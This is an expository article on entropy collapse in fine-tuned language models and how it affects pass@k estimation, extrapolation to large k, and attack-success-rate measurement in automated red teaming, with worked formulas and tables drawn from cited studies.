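# Entropy collapse in language-model sampling and its effect on pass@k and red-team coverage

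## What repeated sampling measures and what entropy collapse is

Entropy collapse is a large drop in the variety of a language model's output during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. The model starts out spreading probability over many possible continuations of a prompt and ends up putting nearly all of it on a few. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed one family of open models through fine-tuning and found that most of the resulting models gave less varied outputs than the one they started from, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing.

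The change matters to anyone who runs a model on the same prompt many times and counts the results. Evaluators do this to find out what a model can do, usually with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a task. They also do it in red teaming, the deliberate search for harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour, to find out how often a model misbehaves. Both measurements count random draws, so they depend on the distribution the model samples from.

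### From logits to a sampled token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole step until the output ends.

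For a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities at $T = 1$ are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Raising $T$ to 2 flattens them to 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102, and lowering it to 0.5 sharpens them to 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their ranking. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. This limit is greedy decoding, which gives the same output every time for the same prompt.

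Most sampling software can also truncate, which means that it sets unlikely tokens to probability zero and rescales the rest before the draw. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, describes the common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
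- Min-p compares each token with the most likely one and drops those that fall too far short: at a setting of 0.1, any token less than a tenth as likely as the top token.

(The k and p in these names are unrelated to the k of pass@k and the success rate p used further down.) The order of temperature scaling and truncation matters for top-p and min-p, as La Rosa points out. In the example at $T = 1$, top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 both drop the fourth token. Applying a temperature of 2 first flattens the distribution, and both rules then keep all four tokens. Top-k with k = 2 keeps two tokens either way.

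### Entropy and its collapse

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ possible outcomes are equally likely.

A distribution over four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 is spread out. Its $-p \ln p$ terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, so its entropy is 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. A distribution with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 is concentrated. The likely token contributes 0.030 and each of the others 0.046, for a total of 0.17 nats. The quantity $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, which is 3.6 for the first distribution and 1.2 for the second. A cruder measure is top-k mass, the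 total probability of the k most likely tokens. For k = 2, it is 0.70 for the first distribution and 0.98 for the second.

Average entropy over real text tends to be close to the concentrated case, because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens. For example, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports 0.227 nats after one pass through a set of training examples and 0.120 nats after 5.8 passes.

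The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Each update raises the probability of the example's next token, given the tokens before it.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers and an automatic check scores them, such as by comparing a final number with the known result or running unit tests on code. Training then makes passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely.

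Training on human preferences uses people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to those choices and trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model.

All of these can narrow the output distribution, for reasons explained later, but a narrower distribution is not necessarily worse. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with RLVR and found that the variety of its responses closely tracked its entropy. Accuracy was less consistently related to entropy. The rank correlation between them ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following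 one, and was weak on most of the others.

### Tokens, answers and strategies

Entropy can be computed over any set of outcomes, so an entropy value is hard to interpret without knowing what the outcomes were. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) computed it in two ways from the same 32 responses per question. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step, averaged over steps and responses. Answer entropy is calculated from the share of the 32 responses that gave each distinct final answer, including wrong answers, with unfinished responses counted as a separate category.

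Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. In ProRL, a small reasoning model trained with RLVR, token entropy was higher than in its reference model (0.52 nats against 0.44), while answer entropy was about half as high (0.66 against 1.30). DAPO-32B, a larger model, showed the same pattern. This is possible because a model can vary its wording a great deal and still reach the same answer.

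Average token entropy can also be low when answer entropy is high. For example, a model might write a 500-token solution in which every token is certain except one, where it picks with equal probability between two methods that lead to different answers. Average token entropy is $\ln 2 / 500$, about 0.0014 nats, which looks like total collapse. Answer entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that routine, low-level tokens dominate the average, so a few important choices barely affect it.

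Taking entropy over whole responses may not avoid the problem. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues that this measure treats all responses alike, and a reasoning task has far more possible wrong responses than right ones. High entropy may therefore reflect little more than a variety of wrong responses.

Strategies are harder to count, because someone has to decide when two solutions use the same one. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat two correct solutions to a mathematics problem as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in technique, setup or viewpoint (coordinates versus classical geometry, for example). A language model grouped the solutions by these criteria. It agreed with human labels on 85% of pairs, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%, so the measure is usable but imprecise. In a 3-billion-parameter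 model, the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79 after RLVR. Over the same training, single-attempt accuracy on a separate olympiad benchmark rose from 15% to 28%.

That figure is a count rather than an entropy, but it serves the same purpose. A true entropy can be calculated when the valid solutions are known in advance. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses puzzles with several correct solutions and divides the entropy by its maximum, so 0 means the same solution every time and 1 means an even spread. Human solvers had a higher average than every AI system in every family of puzzles.

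### Success over many attempts

The single-attempt success rate, $p$, is the probability that one sampled output solves a given task. It belongs to a model together with its decoding settings: change the temperature or the truncation rule and $p$ changes as well. If attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for one task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems for which OpenAI's early code model Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list, the hardest for one that undoes a simple letter-shuffling code. The formula gives:

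| Task | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum selected odd numbers | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Undo the letter shuffle | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

At large k, nearly all further change in the average pass@k comes from the hard task. The table also shows that putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula can greatly overstate pass@k. With $p = 0.358$ and $k = 10$, the formula gives 0.988, far above the true average of 0.631. In practice $p$ is unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from a finite batch of samples, with a correction that the next section explains.

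Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, define a question's hardness as the number of attempts that brings the chance of at least one success to $1 - 1/e$, about 63%. When the chance of success per attempt, $p$, is small, this number is close to $1/p$, so the letter-shuffle task needs about 200 attempts. Wu and colleagues make the same point about evaluators, who rarely see a success in $n$ samples if its probability is far below $1/n$.

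With untruncated softmax sampling, the success rate $p$ is never exactly zero on a task with a correct solution short enough to fit, because every token, and therefore every finite text, has some probability. In that literal sense, the model can solve any such task given enough attempts. Truncation removes that guarantee because it may cut off the only tokens that lead to a solution. Greedy decoding is the extreme case. Orly and colleagues note that at temperature zero $p$ is either 0 or 1, so repeating the attempt adds nothing.

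### Red teaming as repeated sampling

People can do red teaming entirely by hand, but much of it is now automated, following the pattern in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One language model, the attack generator, writes test prompts, and the target model, whose safety is being tested, responds to them. A judge, either a classifier or a person, decides whether each response counts as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of test goals that the judge counts as met, with either one sample per goal (one-shot) or K samples, of which at least one must succeed (best-of-K). For one test prompt with K independent samples, the pass@k formula applies unchanged, with a harmful response in place of a correct one.

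*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attack success rate from the quantity it estimates, a distinction evaluators often skip. That quantity is the probability of harm by the proper criterion, over some population of prompts, for a target with a particular configuration, including its temperature and decoding scheme. The judge only approximates the criterion, and may do so poorly. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight judging methods to identical outputs and found that the choice of method and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust.

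The prompts also limit what the result shows. Perez and colleagues treat a run without failures as evidence of low risk only on the distribution of cases tested. The attack generator is itself a language model, so the prompts it writes can also lack variety.

### The two questions

An evaluator who samples a model repeatedly usually wants to know either whether the model can do something at all or how often it will do it in use. One success answers the first question, so many attempts and favourable settings are appropriate. Answering the second requires measuring $p$ at the settings and on the prompts that users will have. La Rosa found that default temperatures cluster between 0.6 and 1.0, with 0.6 in the configuration of one Llama model, 0.8 in a popular program for running models locally, and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs.

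A narrow output distribution affects both answers. Suppose the outcomes in the two four-way distributions above are strategies for a problem, and only the last one works. With the spread-out distribution, $p$ is 0.1, and 20 attempts succeed at least once with probability 0.88. After the collapse, $p$ is 0.01 and that probability is 0.18. If the first strategy were the one that worked, the same collapse would raise $p$ from 0.4 to 0.97, a large gain in reliability. The entropies are the same in both cases, so an evaluator cannot tell from entropy alone whether the collapse raised or lowered $p$.

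The sampling is still valid in both cases. Twenty outputs from a collapsed model may be nearly identical and still be independent draws, and the share of successes among them is still an unbiased estimate of $p$. The collapse changed $p$. An evaluator who sees 20 failures may wrongly conclude that the skill is absent, when the base model, or the same model at another temperature, might show it readily. If evaluators are looking for a harmful answer instead of a working strategy, they may wrongly conclude from 20 harmless samples that the model is safe. At $p = 0.01$, there is an 82% chance that 20 samples contain no harmful answer, but a million uses under the same conditions would produce about ten thousand.

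## Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

Since the success rate $p$ is unknown, an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from $n$ samples per task and the number $c$ that passed. The simplest method is to draw exactly $k$ samples per task and record whether any passed. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each task contributes a single 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues reduce the noise by drawing more than $k$ samples and using all of them.

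### The unbiased estimator

Any $k$ of the $n$ samples make a fair trial of $k$ independent attempts. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick such a group, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of the groups contain only failures. The estimate is the share of groups with at least one success:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the same estimate as the probability that $k$ runs picked at random from the batch include at least one success. If fewer than $k$ runs failed, every group of $k$ includes a success, so the estimate is 1.

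The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. Each group consists of $k$ independent attempts, so the probability that all of them fail is $(1-p)^k$. The expected share of all-failure groups is also $(1-p)^k$, even though the groups overlap, because the expected value of an average equals the average of the expected values whether or not the items are independent.

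The binomial coefficients get very large ($\binom{200}{100}$ is about $9 \times 10^{58}$), so software should compute the failure share as a product of $k$ fractions, $\frac{n-c}{n} \cdot \frac{n-c-1}{n-1} \cdots$.

Putting the observed rate $c/n$ into the formula for pass@k gives the plug-in estimate $1 - (1 - c/n)^k$, which tends to be too low. With $n = 10$, $c = 1$ and $k = 5$, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five leave out the one success, so the unbiased estimate is 0.50. The plug-in estimate is $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the plug-in estimate's implicit drawing with replacement, which allows a group to contain the same failure twice and so makes all-failure groups too common.

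At first sight the plug-in looks like the better of the two. If $p$ really is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.41, exactly what the plug-in gives. But one success in ten is only one of the results the evaluator might get:

| Successes in 10 | Probability if p = 0.1 | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
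| 3 | 0.057 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| Average over all counts | | 0.410 | 0.349 |

About a third of batches contain no success, and both estimates are then 0. To be right on average, an estimator has to be too high on some of the other batches. The plug-in estimator isn't high enough on those, so it is too low on average. This bias shrinks as $n$ grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some remains even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. A model can therefore look better simply because someone sampled it more.

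### What entropy collapse does to the estimate

The proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes that attempts at a task are independent and all have the same success rate $p$. Entropy collapse violates neither assumption, so it does not bias the estimator, but it changes pass@k itself by changing $p$. Jeong (2026) notes in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that for a single task, the variety of a model's outputs affects pass@k only by changing the total probability of the outputs that the checker accepts. A model that always writes the same correct proof has $p = 1$, and so does a model that always writes one of a thousand different correct proofs.

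The assumptions do fail when a cache returns a stored response or a random seed is left unchanged, because the samples are then copies instead of fresh draws. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also excludes methods in which later attempts use earlier ones, such as repairing code from error messages. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) points out that $p$ depends on more than the decoding settings, since a new length limit, answer parser or scorer changes the quantity being measured.

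People make the mistakes associated with collapse after estimating pass@k, when they extend the curve to a $k$ larger than $n$ or treat a flat curve as the limit of the model's ability.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 0.10 on the same 100 tasks. Let $p$ be the probability that a model solves a given task in one attempt. The "even" model has $p = 0.10$ on every task, while the "polarised" model has $p = 1$ on ten tasks and $p = 0$ on the other ninety. The even model fails all 100 attempts at a given task with probability $0.9^{100}$, about 0.00003, so its pass@100 is above 0.999. The polarised model still solves only its ten tasks, so its pass@100 is 0.10. A third, "nearly polarised" model has $p = 1$ on ten tasks and $p = 0.001$ on the rest.

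| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.100 | 0.651 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Polarised | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Nearly polarised | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.669 |

For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when all tasks have the same $p$ (the even model) and lowest when every $p$ is 0 or 1 (the polarised model). A pass@1 of 0.10 on its own is therefore compatible with almost any pass@100 from 0.10 upwards.

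With one sample per task, both models produce about ten successes, so an evaluator can't tell them apart. With ten samples per task, the even model solves about 65 tasks at least once, while the polarised model still solves only ten.

Distinguishing the polarised model from the nearly polarised one is much harder. Ten samples on each of the ninety hard tasks make 900 samples, and the nearly polarised model fails all of them with probability $0.999^{900}$, or 41%. In that case, the evaluator sees a flat line at 0.10 for both models. That is close to the nearly polarised model's true pass@10 of 0.109, but far below the two thirds of the benchmark it would solve with 1,000 attempts per task.

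People can also read too much into a high pass@k. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) considers a benchmark in which each task always starts from the same state. A program that records $k$ attempts by an agent and replays a successful one has an expected score equal to the agent's pass@k. As $k$ grows, that score approaches 1 on every task where $p$ is above zero.

### Why rare successes decide the curve beyond n

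The estimator works only for $k \le n$. Evaluators often want to estimate pass@k for a much larger $k$, for example because a model will receive the same kind of request millions of times, so they extrapolate.

The probability of failing a single task on all $k$ attempts, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially with $k$. The average over a benchmark usually falls much more slowly, because the easy tasks are solved early and the tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that if the density of tasks near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, then for large $k$ the average failure rate is proportional to $k^{-b}$, a power law. (Their theorem concerns the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is nearly equal to the failure rate when that rate is small.) They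 also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies this shape near zero.

When success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, $b$ is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly $1/(k+1)$, so ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate to about a tenth. If more tasks have success rates near zero, $b$ might be 0.3, and ten times as many attempts would only halve the failure rate.

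Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on small open models attempting 128 competition mathematics problems and on commercial and open models facing 159 harmful requests. On the harmful requests, one model, Llama 3 8B, failed to comply at a rate that fell faster than a power law. Every request had succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no concentration of requests with success rates near zero.

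A small sample contains hardly any information about tasks with a very low success rate $p$. At $k = 1000$, tasks with $p$ around 0.001 matter a great deal, but 16 samples of such a task contain no success 98% of the time. The task then looks the same as one with $p = 0.0001$ or $p = 0$. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives an example from RLVR training with eight samples per problem. The smallest nonzero success rate that the training software can record is 1/8, which gives a plug-in estimate of pass@256 of practically 1. If no sample succeeds, the estimate is 0. A problem with $p = 0.01$ gets this estimate of 0 92% of the time, although its true pass@256 is about 0.92.

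### More tasks do not replace more samples

Singh and Singh prove that adding tasks to a benchmark can reveal only part of the distribution of success rates when the number of samples per task is fixed. They treat each task's success rate $p$ as a random draw from that distribution. With $n$ samples per task, the complete set of success counts determines the averages of $p$, $p^2$, and so on up to $p^n$, and nothing more about the distribution. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree $k$ in $p$, so these averages determine the average pass@k for every $k$ up to $n$, but in general not for larger $k$.

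The even and polarised models are the simplest case. At $n = 1$, the counts depend only on the average of $p$, which is 0.10 for both, so a million more tasks of the same two kinds would not help distinguish them. Singh and Singh construct two distributions, one uniform and one with a finite number of separate success rates, that produce identical counts for up to 64 samples per task. As $k$ grows, the failure rate falls only as $1/(k+1)$ under the uniform distribution but eventually falls exponentially under the other.

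To see how much this matters on real data, they used a public set of results from Brown and colleagues, which has 10,000 graded attempts per task. They computed the counts that an evaluator with 16 or 64 samples per task would see, and then the full range of pass@1000 values compatible with those counts:

| Model and benchmark | pass@1000 from 10,000 attempts | Compatible range, n = 16 | Compatible range, n = 64 |
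|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, competition mathematics | 0.933 | 0.832–0.999 | 0.932–0.934 |
| Llama 3 70B, competition mathematics | 0.969 | 0.925–1.000 | 0.968–0.969 |
| Llama 3 70B, school word problems | 0.998 | 0.995–0.998 | 0.998 |
| Llama 3 70B, programming contests | 0.287 | 0.225–0.497 | 0.287 |

The scale affects how serious the ambiguity looks. Singh and Singh emphasise failure rates, which in the second row differ by a factor of more than 2,600 between the ends of the range at $n = 16$. On the pass@k scale, the same range runs from 0.925 to nearly 1, a difference many evaluators could accept. The programming contests have the smallest ratio of failure rates in the table but the widest range of pass@1000.

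The narrow ranges at $n = 64$ are optimistic because the calculation assumes unlimited tasks and therefore exact counts. With a real benchmark, the counts are uncertain. Singh and Singh provide a simple interval that allows for this. It starts from a standard 95% interval $[a, b]$ for the proportion of tasks with no success in $n$ samples. For any $k \ge n$, the average failure rate at $k$ samples then lies between $a^{k/n}$ and $b$ with at least 95% confidence. For the first row of the table at $n = 16$, a typical result puts pass@1000 anywhere between 0.58 and 1. The interval is deliberately crude, since it ignores how many successes the other tasks had, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

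### Fitting the distribution of success rates

Most forecasts assume a shape for the pass@k curve. The oldest approach fits a straight line to the measured curve on logarithmic axes and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues list several reasons why this goes wrong. The points on the curve all come from the same counts, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. The slope may also change at large $k$. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted impossible pass rates above 1.

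The alternative is to fit the distribution of $p$ and calculate pass@k from it. Schaeffer and colleagues used families of curves related to the beta distribution, which is defined between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They sorted the observed success rates into bins, with one bin for all rates too small for the sample to resolve, and chose the curve whose probability in each bin best matched the data. On synthetic data, this method's error in the exponent $b$ was about a tenth of the straight-line method's.

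Kazdan and colleagues found that the bins still produced forecasts that were too low at large $k$. They fit the beta distribution directly to the raw counts instead, using the probability of seeing $c$ successes in $n$ attempts when $p$ itself comes from a beta distribution (the beta-binomial model). The forecast then has a closed form in which $B$ is the beta function:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha, \beta + k)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}$$

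In tests against results with 10,000 attempts per task on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, the method's predictions up to $k = 1000$ were more accurate than those of the older methods. This is good evidence for the method on similar benchmarks. It doesn't show that success rates follow a beta distribution in general, and entropy collapse is one reason they may not.

### How polarised success rates mislead the fits

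Near zero, a beta distribution behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$, so $\alpha$ corresponds to the exponent $b$ and controls the forecast at large $k$. The data that determine $\alpha$ come mostly from tasks with a few successes. Collapse tends to leave fewer of these tasks, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has $p$ near 1 where that answer is right and near 0 where it is wrong. In the extreme case of greedy decoding, every success rate is exactly 0 or 1, as Orly and colleagues note. Fine-tuned models at ordinary temperatures don't reach that extreme, but the closer they get, the more the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution rather than on the data.

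Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on an artificial benchmark of this kind, in which half the tasks have $p = 0.3$ and half have $p = 0$, so the true pass@k levels off at 0.5. When they sampled all tasks equally, their forecast was too high because the fit could not separate impossible tasks from hard ones. By a rough calculation, the beta distribution with the same mean and variance as this benchmark ($\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta \approx 4$) gives a pass@1000 of 0.98. No beta distribution can produce the plateau at 0.5, because every beta distribution implies that pass@k approaches 1 as k grows.

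Singh and Singh found a similar error in real data. Of the 127 school word problems in their comparison, Llama 3 70B solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the others in more than 20% of attempts. The beta-binomial fit at 64 samples per task predicted a failure rate of 0.00001 at $k = 1000$, but the estimate from the 10,000-attempt data was about 0.002. On the mathematics and programming benchmarks, the fit instead predicted too many failures, 6% to 43% more than Singh and Singh's central estimate.

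A straight-line fit can also make the opposite mistake and predict too low a value when the measured curve is flat. If the nearly polarised model happens to solve none of its ninety hard tasks during measurement, the measured pass@k is 0.10 at every $k$ up to 10. The line through those points predicts 0.10 at $k = 1000$, but the true value is 0.67. An evaluator therefore can't tell from collapse alone whether to correct a forecast up or down.

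### Uncertainty over samples and over tasks

Even for $k \le n$, a pass@k score needs a margin of error. For one task, the uncertainty comes from the random draws. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives the exact standard error, where $h(c)$ is the unbiased estimate that results from $c$ successes:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{c=0}^{n} h(c)^2 \binom{n}{c} p^c (1-p)^{n-c} - \left(1 - (1-p)^k\right)^2}$$

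For a task with $p = 0.01$, the true pass@100 is 0.63. The standard error of the estimate is 0.48 with 100 samples, 0.30 with 200 and 0.20 with 400. Averaging over $M$ independent tasks divides the standard error by $\sqrt{M}$, so a benchmark of 100 such tasks would have standard errors of about 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02.

The choice of tasks adds uncertainty of its own if the score is supposed to apply to other tasks of the same kind. Across a benchmark, the variance of the score is

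$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\text{variance of true pass@}k\text{ between tasks} + \text{average sampling variance within tasks}\right)$$

With 100 tasks, $n = 10$ and $k = 5$, the even model's score has a standard error of 0.033, all of it from sampling. The polarised model gives the same result on every run, so its standard error of 0.030 comes entirely from which tasks happened to be on the benchmark. Its score has no error as a measure of performance on these particular 100 tasks. More samples per task would reduce the standard error only for the even model, while more tasks would reduce it for both.

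To get a standard error, an evaluator can calculate the unbiased estimate for each task, take the standard deviation of those estimates across tasks and divide by $\sqrt{M}$. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. This standard error covers both variation across tasks and sampling noise within each task, because noise in the individual estimates widens the spread between them. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses the same formula but describes it as reflecting variation across problems and not across repeated generations.

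The bootstrap in *One Success Isn't Reliability* works for the same reason. It draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all 20 outcomes of each task together, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. Adding a separate allowance for sampling noise would count it twice. Two cases need more care:

- Near-duplicate tasks carry less information than their number suggests. The evaluator should resample them as a group, or the interval will be too narrow.
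- If no task shows a success, both methods give an interval of zero width, which is plainly wrong. An exact binomial bound is necessary there.

### Choosing n

The direct estimate requires $n \ge k$, and $n = k$ is the noisiest choice. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends an $n$ between $2k$ and $4k$, based on the largest sampling error that any value of $p$ could cause. On a benchmark of 974 short programming problems, the worst-case 95% margin of error was at most 2 percentage points. The standard errors above support this advice. At $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, going from $n = k$ to $n = 2k$ removes more than a third of the error, and doubling $n$ again removes a third of what remains. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for $k$ up to 100, or 32,800 programs across their 164 problems.

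The evaluator should set $n$ to at least twice the largest $k$ needed to answer the question, and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks. If the budget doesn't cover $2k$ samples on a reasonable number of tasks, it is better to report pass@k at a smaller $k$ with a usable interval than to forecast it at the larger one.

An easy check is to discard some of the samples and see whether the score changes. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) cut 64 attempts per question to 48 or 32, and its category averages changed by less than 0.006 on average and always by less than 0.02. The check is somewhat lenient because the smaller sample is part of the larger one, so the two share much of their noise. It also can't reveal tasks that would take hundreds of attempts to solve.

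Sampling some tasks more than others can help when $k$ has to exceed $n$. Kazdan and colleagues show that for a simple plug-in estimator with known success rates, the best number of samples for a task is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$. At $k = 100$ this peaks at $p = 0.005$ and is practically zero at $p = 0.3$. Since $p$ is unknown, their procedure always samples next from the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. On the artificial benchmark where half the tasks are impossible, this quickly brought the forecast to the true value. It helped little where most tasks were hard, because there were few easy tasks to divert samples from.

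The drawback is that the number of attempts now depends on the results, whereas the proof of unbiasedness assumes that $n$ was fixed in advance. An evaluator who wants both an unbiased direct estimate and a forecast should draw a fixed $n$ on every task for the direct estimate and use the extra attempts only for the forecast. Singh and Singh recommend reporting a forecast separately from the direct estimate, together with the range that the counts alone allow and a test of the forecast on attempts not used to fit it.

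## How fine-tuning narrows the output distribution and how to measure it

Fine-tuning can take probability away from wrong answers, rewordings of the same answer, or correct answers that the base model occasionally found. All three lower entropy, but only the last makes success over many attempts less likely. Which one happens depends on the training method and how heavily the model is trained.

### Overconfidence from supervised fine-tuning

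SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each token of an example answer is $-\ln \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability the model gives that token. If a token has probability 0.6, greedy decoding would already choose it, but the loss is still 0.51. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11, and raising it to 0.99 cuts it to 0.01. The size of the gradient on the token's logit is proportional to $1 - \hat{p}$, so it shrinks as $\hat{p}$ approaches 1 but never reaches zero. The added probability is taken from the other tokens, including any that would begin an equally good answer.

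If the training data contain many different answers to similar prompts, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces that variety. Often, though, the data contain only one answer per prompt, and training repeats it several times. The loss is then lowest when the model gives that answer all the probability. Some of this confidence carries over to new prompts, where the model's most probable answer may well be wrong.

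Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on competition mathematics in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They trained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 problems to give the final answer without reasoning, then tested it on 500 others.

| Epochs | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@k at k ≈ 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
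| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

An evaluator who looked only at pass@1 would keep training, and one who cared about 256 attempts would stop after the first epoch.

This reversal can't happen on a single problem, where pass@k rises whenever $p$ does. It takes several problems, with gains on some and losses on others. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to every problem, and its favourite is right on 60% of problems and the runner-up on the other 40%. If the favourite always gets probability $q$, then

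$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - 0.6(1-q)^k - 0.4q^k$$

With one attempt, $q = 1$ is the best choice and scores 0.60. With ten attempts, $q = 1$ still scores 0.60, $q = 0.99$ scores 0.64, and $q = 0.51$ scores 0.999. Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove a general version of this for models whose more confident answers are more often correct. The best possible model for $k$ attempts has an upper limit on its confidence in any one answer, which falls as $k$ grows.

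The trained model instead assigned a higher probability to its greedy answer with each epoch, although only a small portion of its highly confident answers were correct. Easy problems did the most damage. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest ones was already worsening test performance over many attempts.

Answering without reasoning is an unusually harsh test, and SFT doesn't always have this effect. Wu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics data with SFT and with RLVR. Success over 256 attempts rose or stayed the same on all six benchmarks after SFT, but fell on four of them after RLVR. The problem seems to come from too much SFT on data with too little variety.

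### Why RLVR favours likely tokens

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used RLVR algorithm. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and the automatic check scores them. The advantage of a response is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO then raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one.

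Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculated what one such change does to next-token entropy. If the logit of token $k$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon \, p_k (H + \ln p_k)$$

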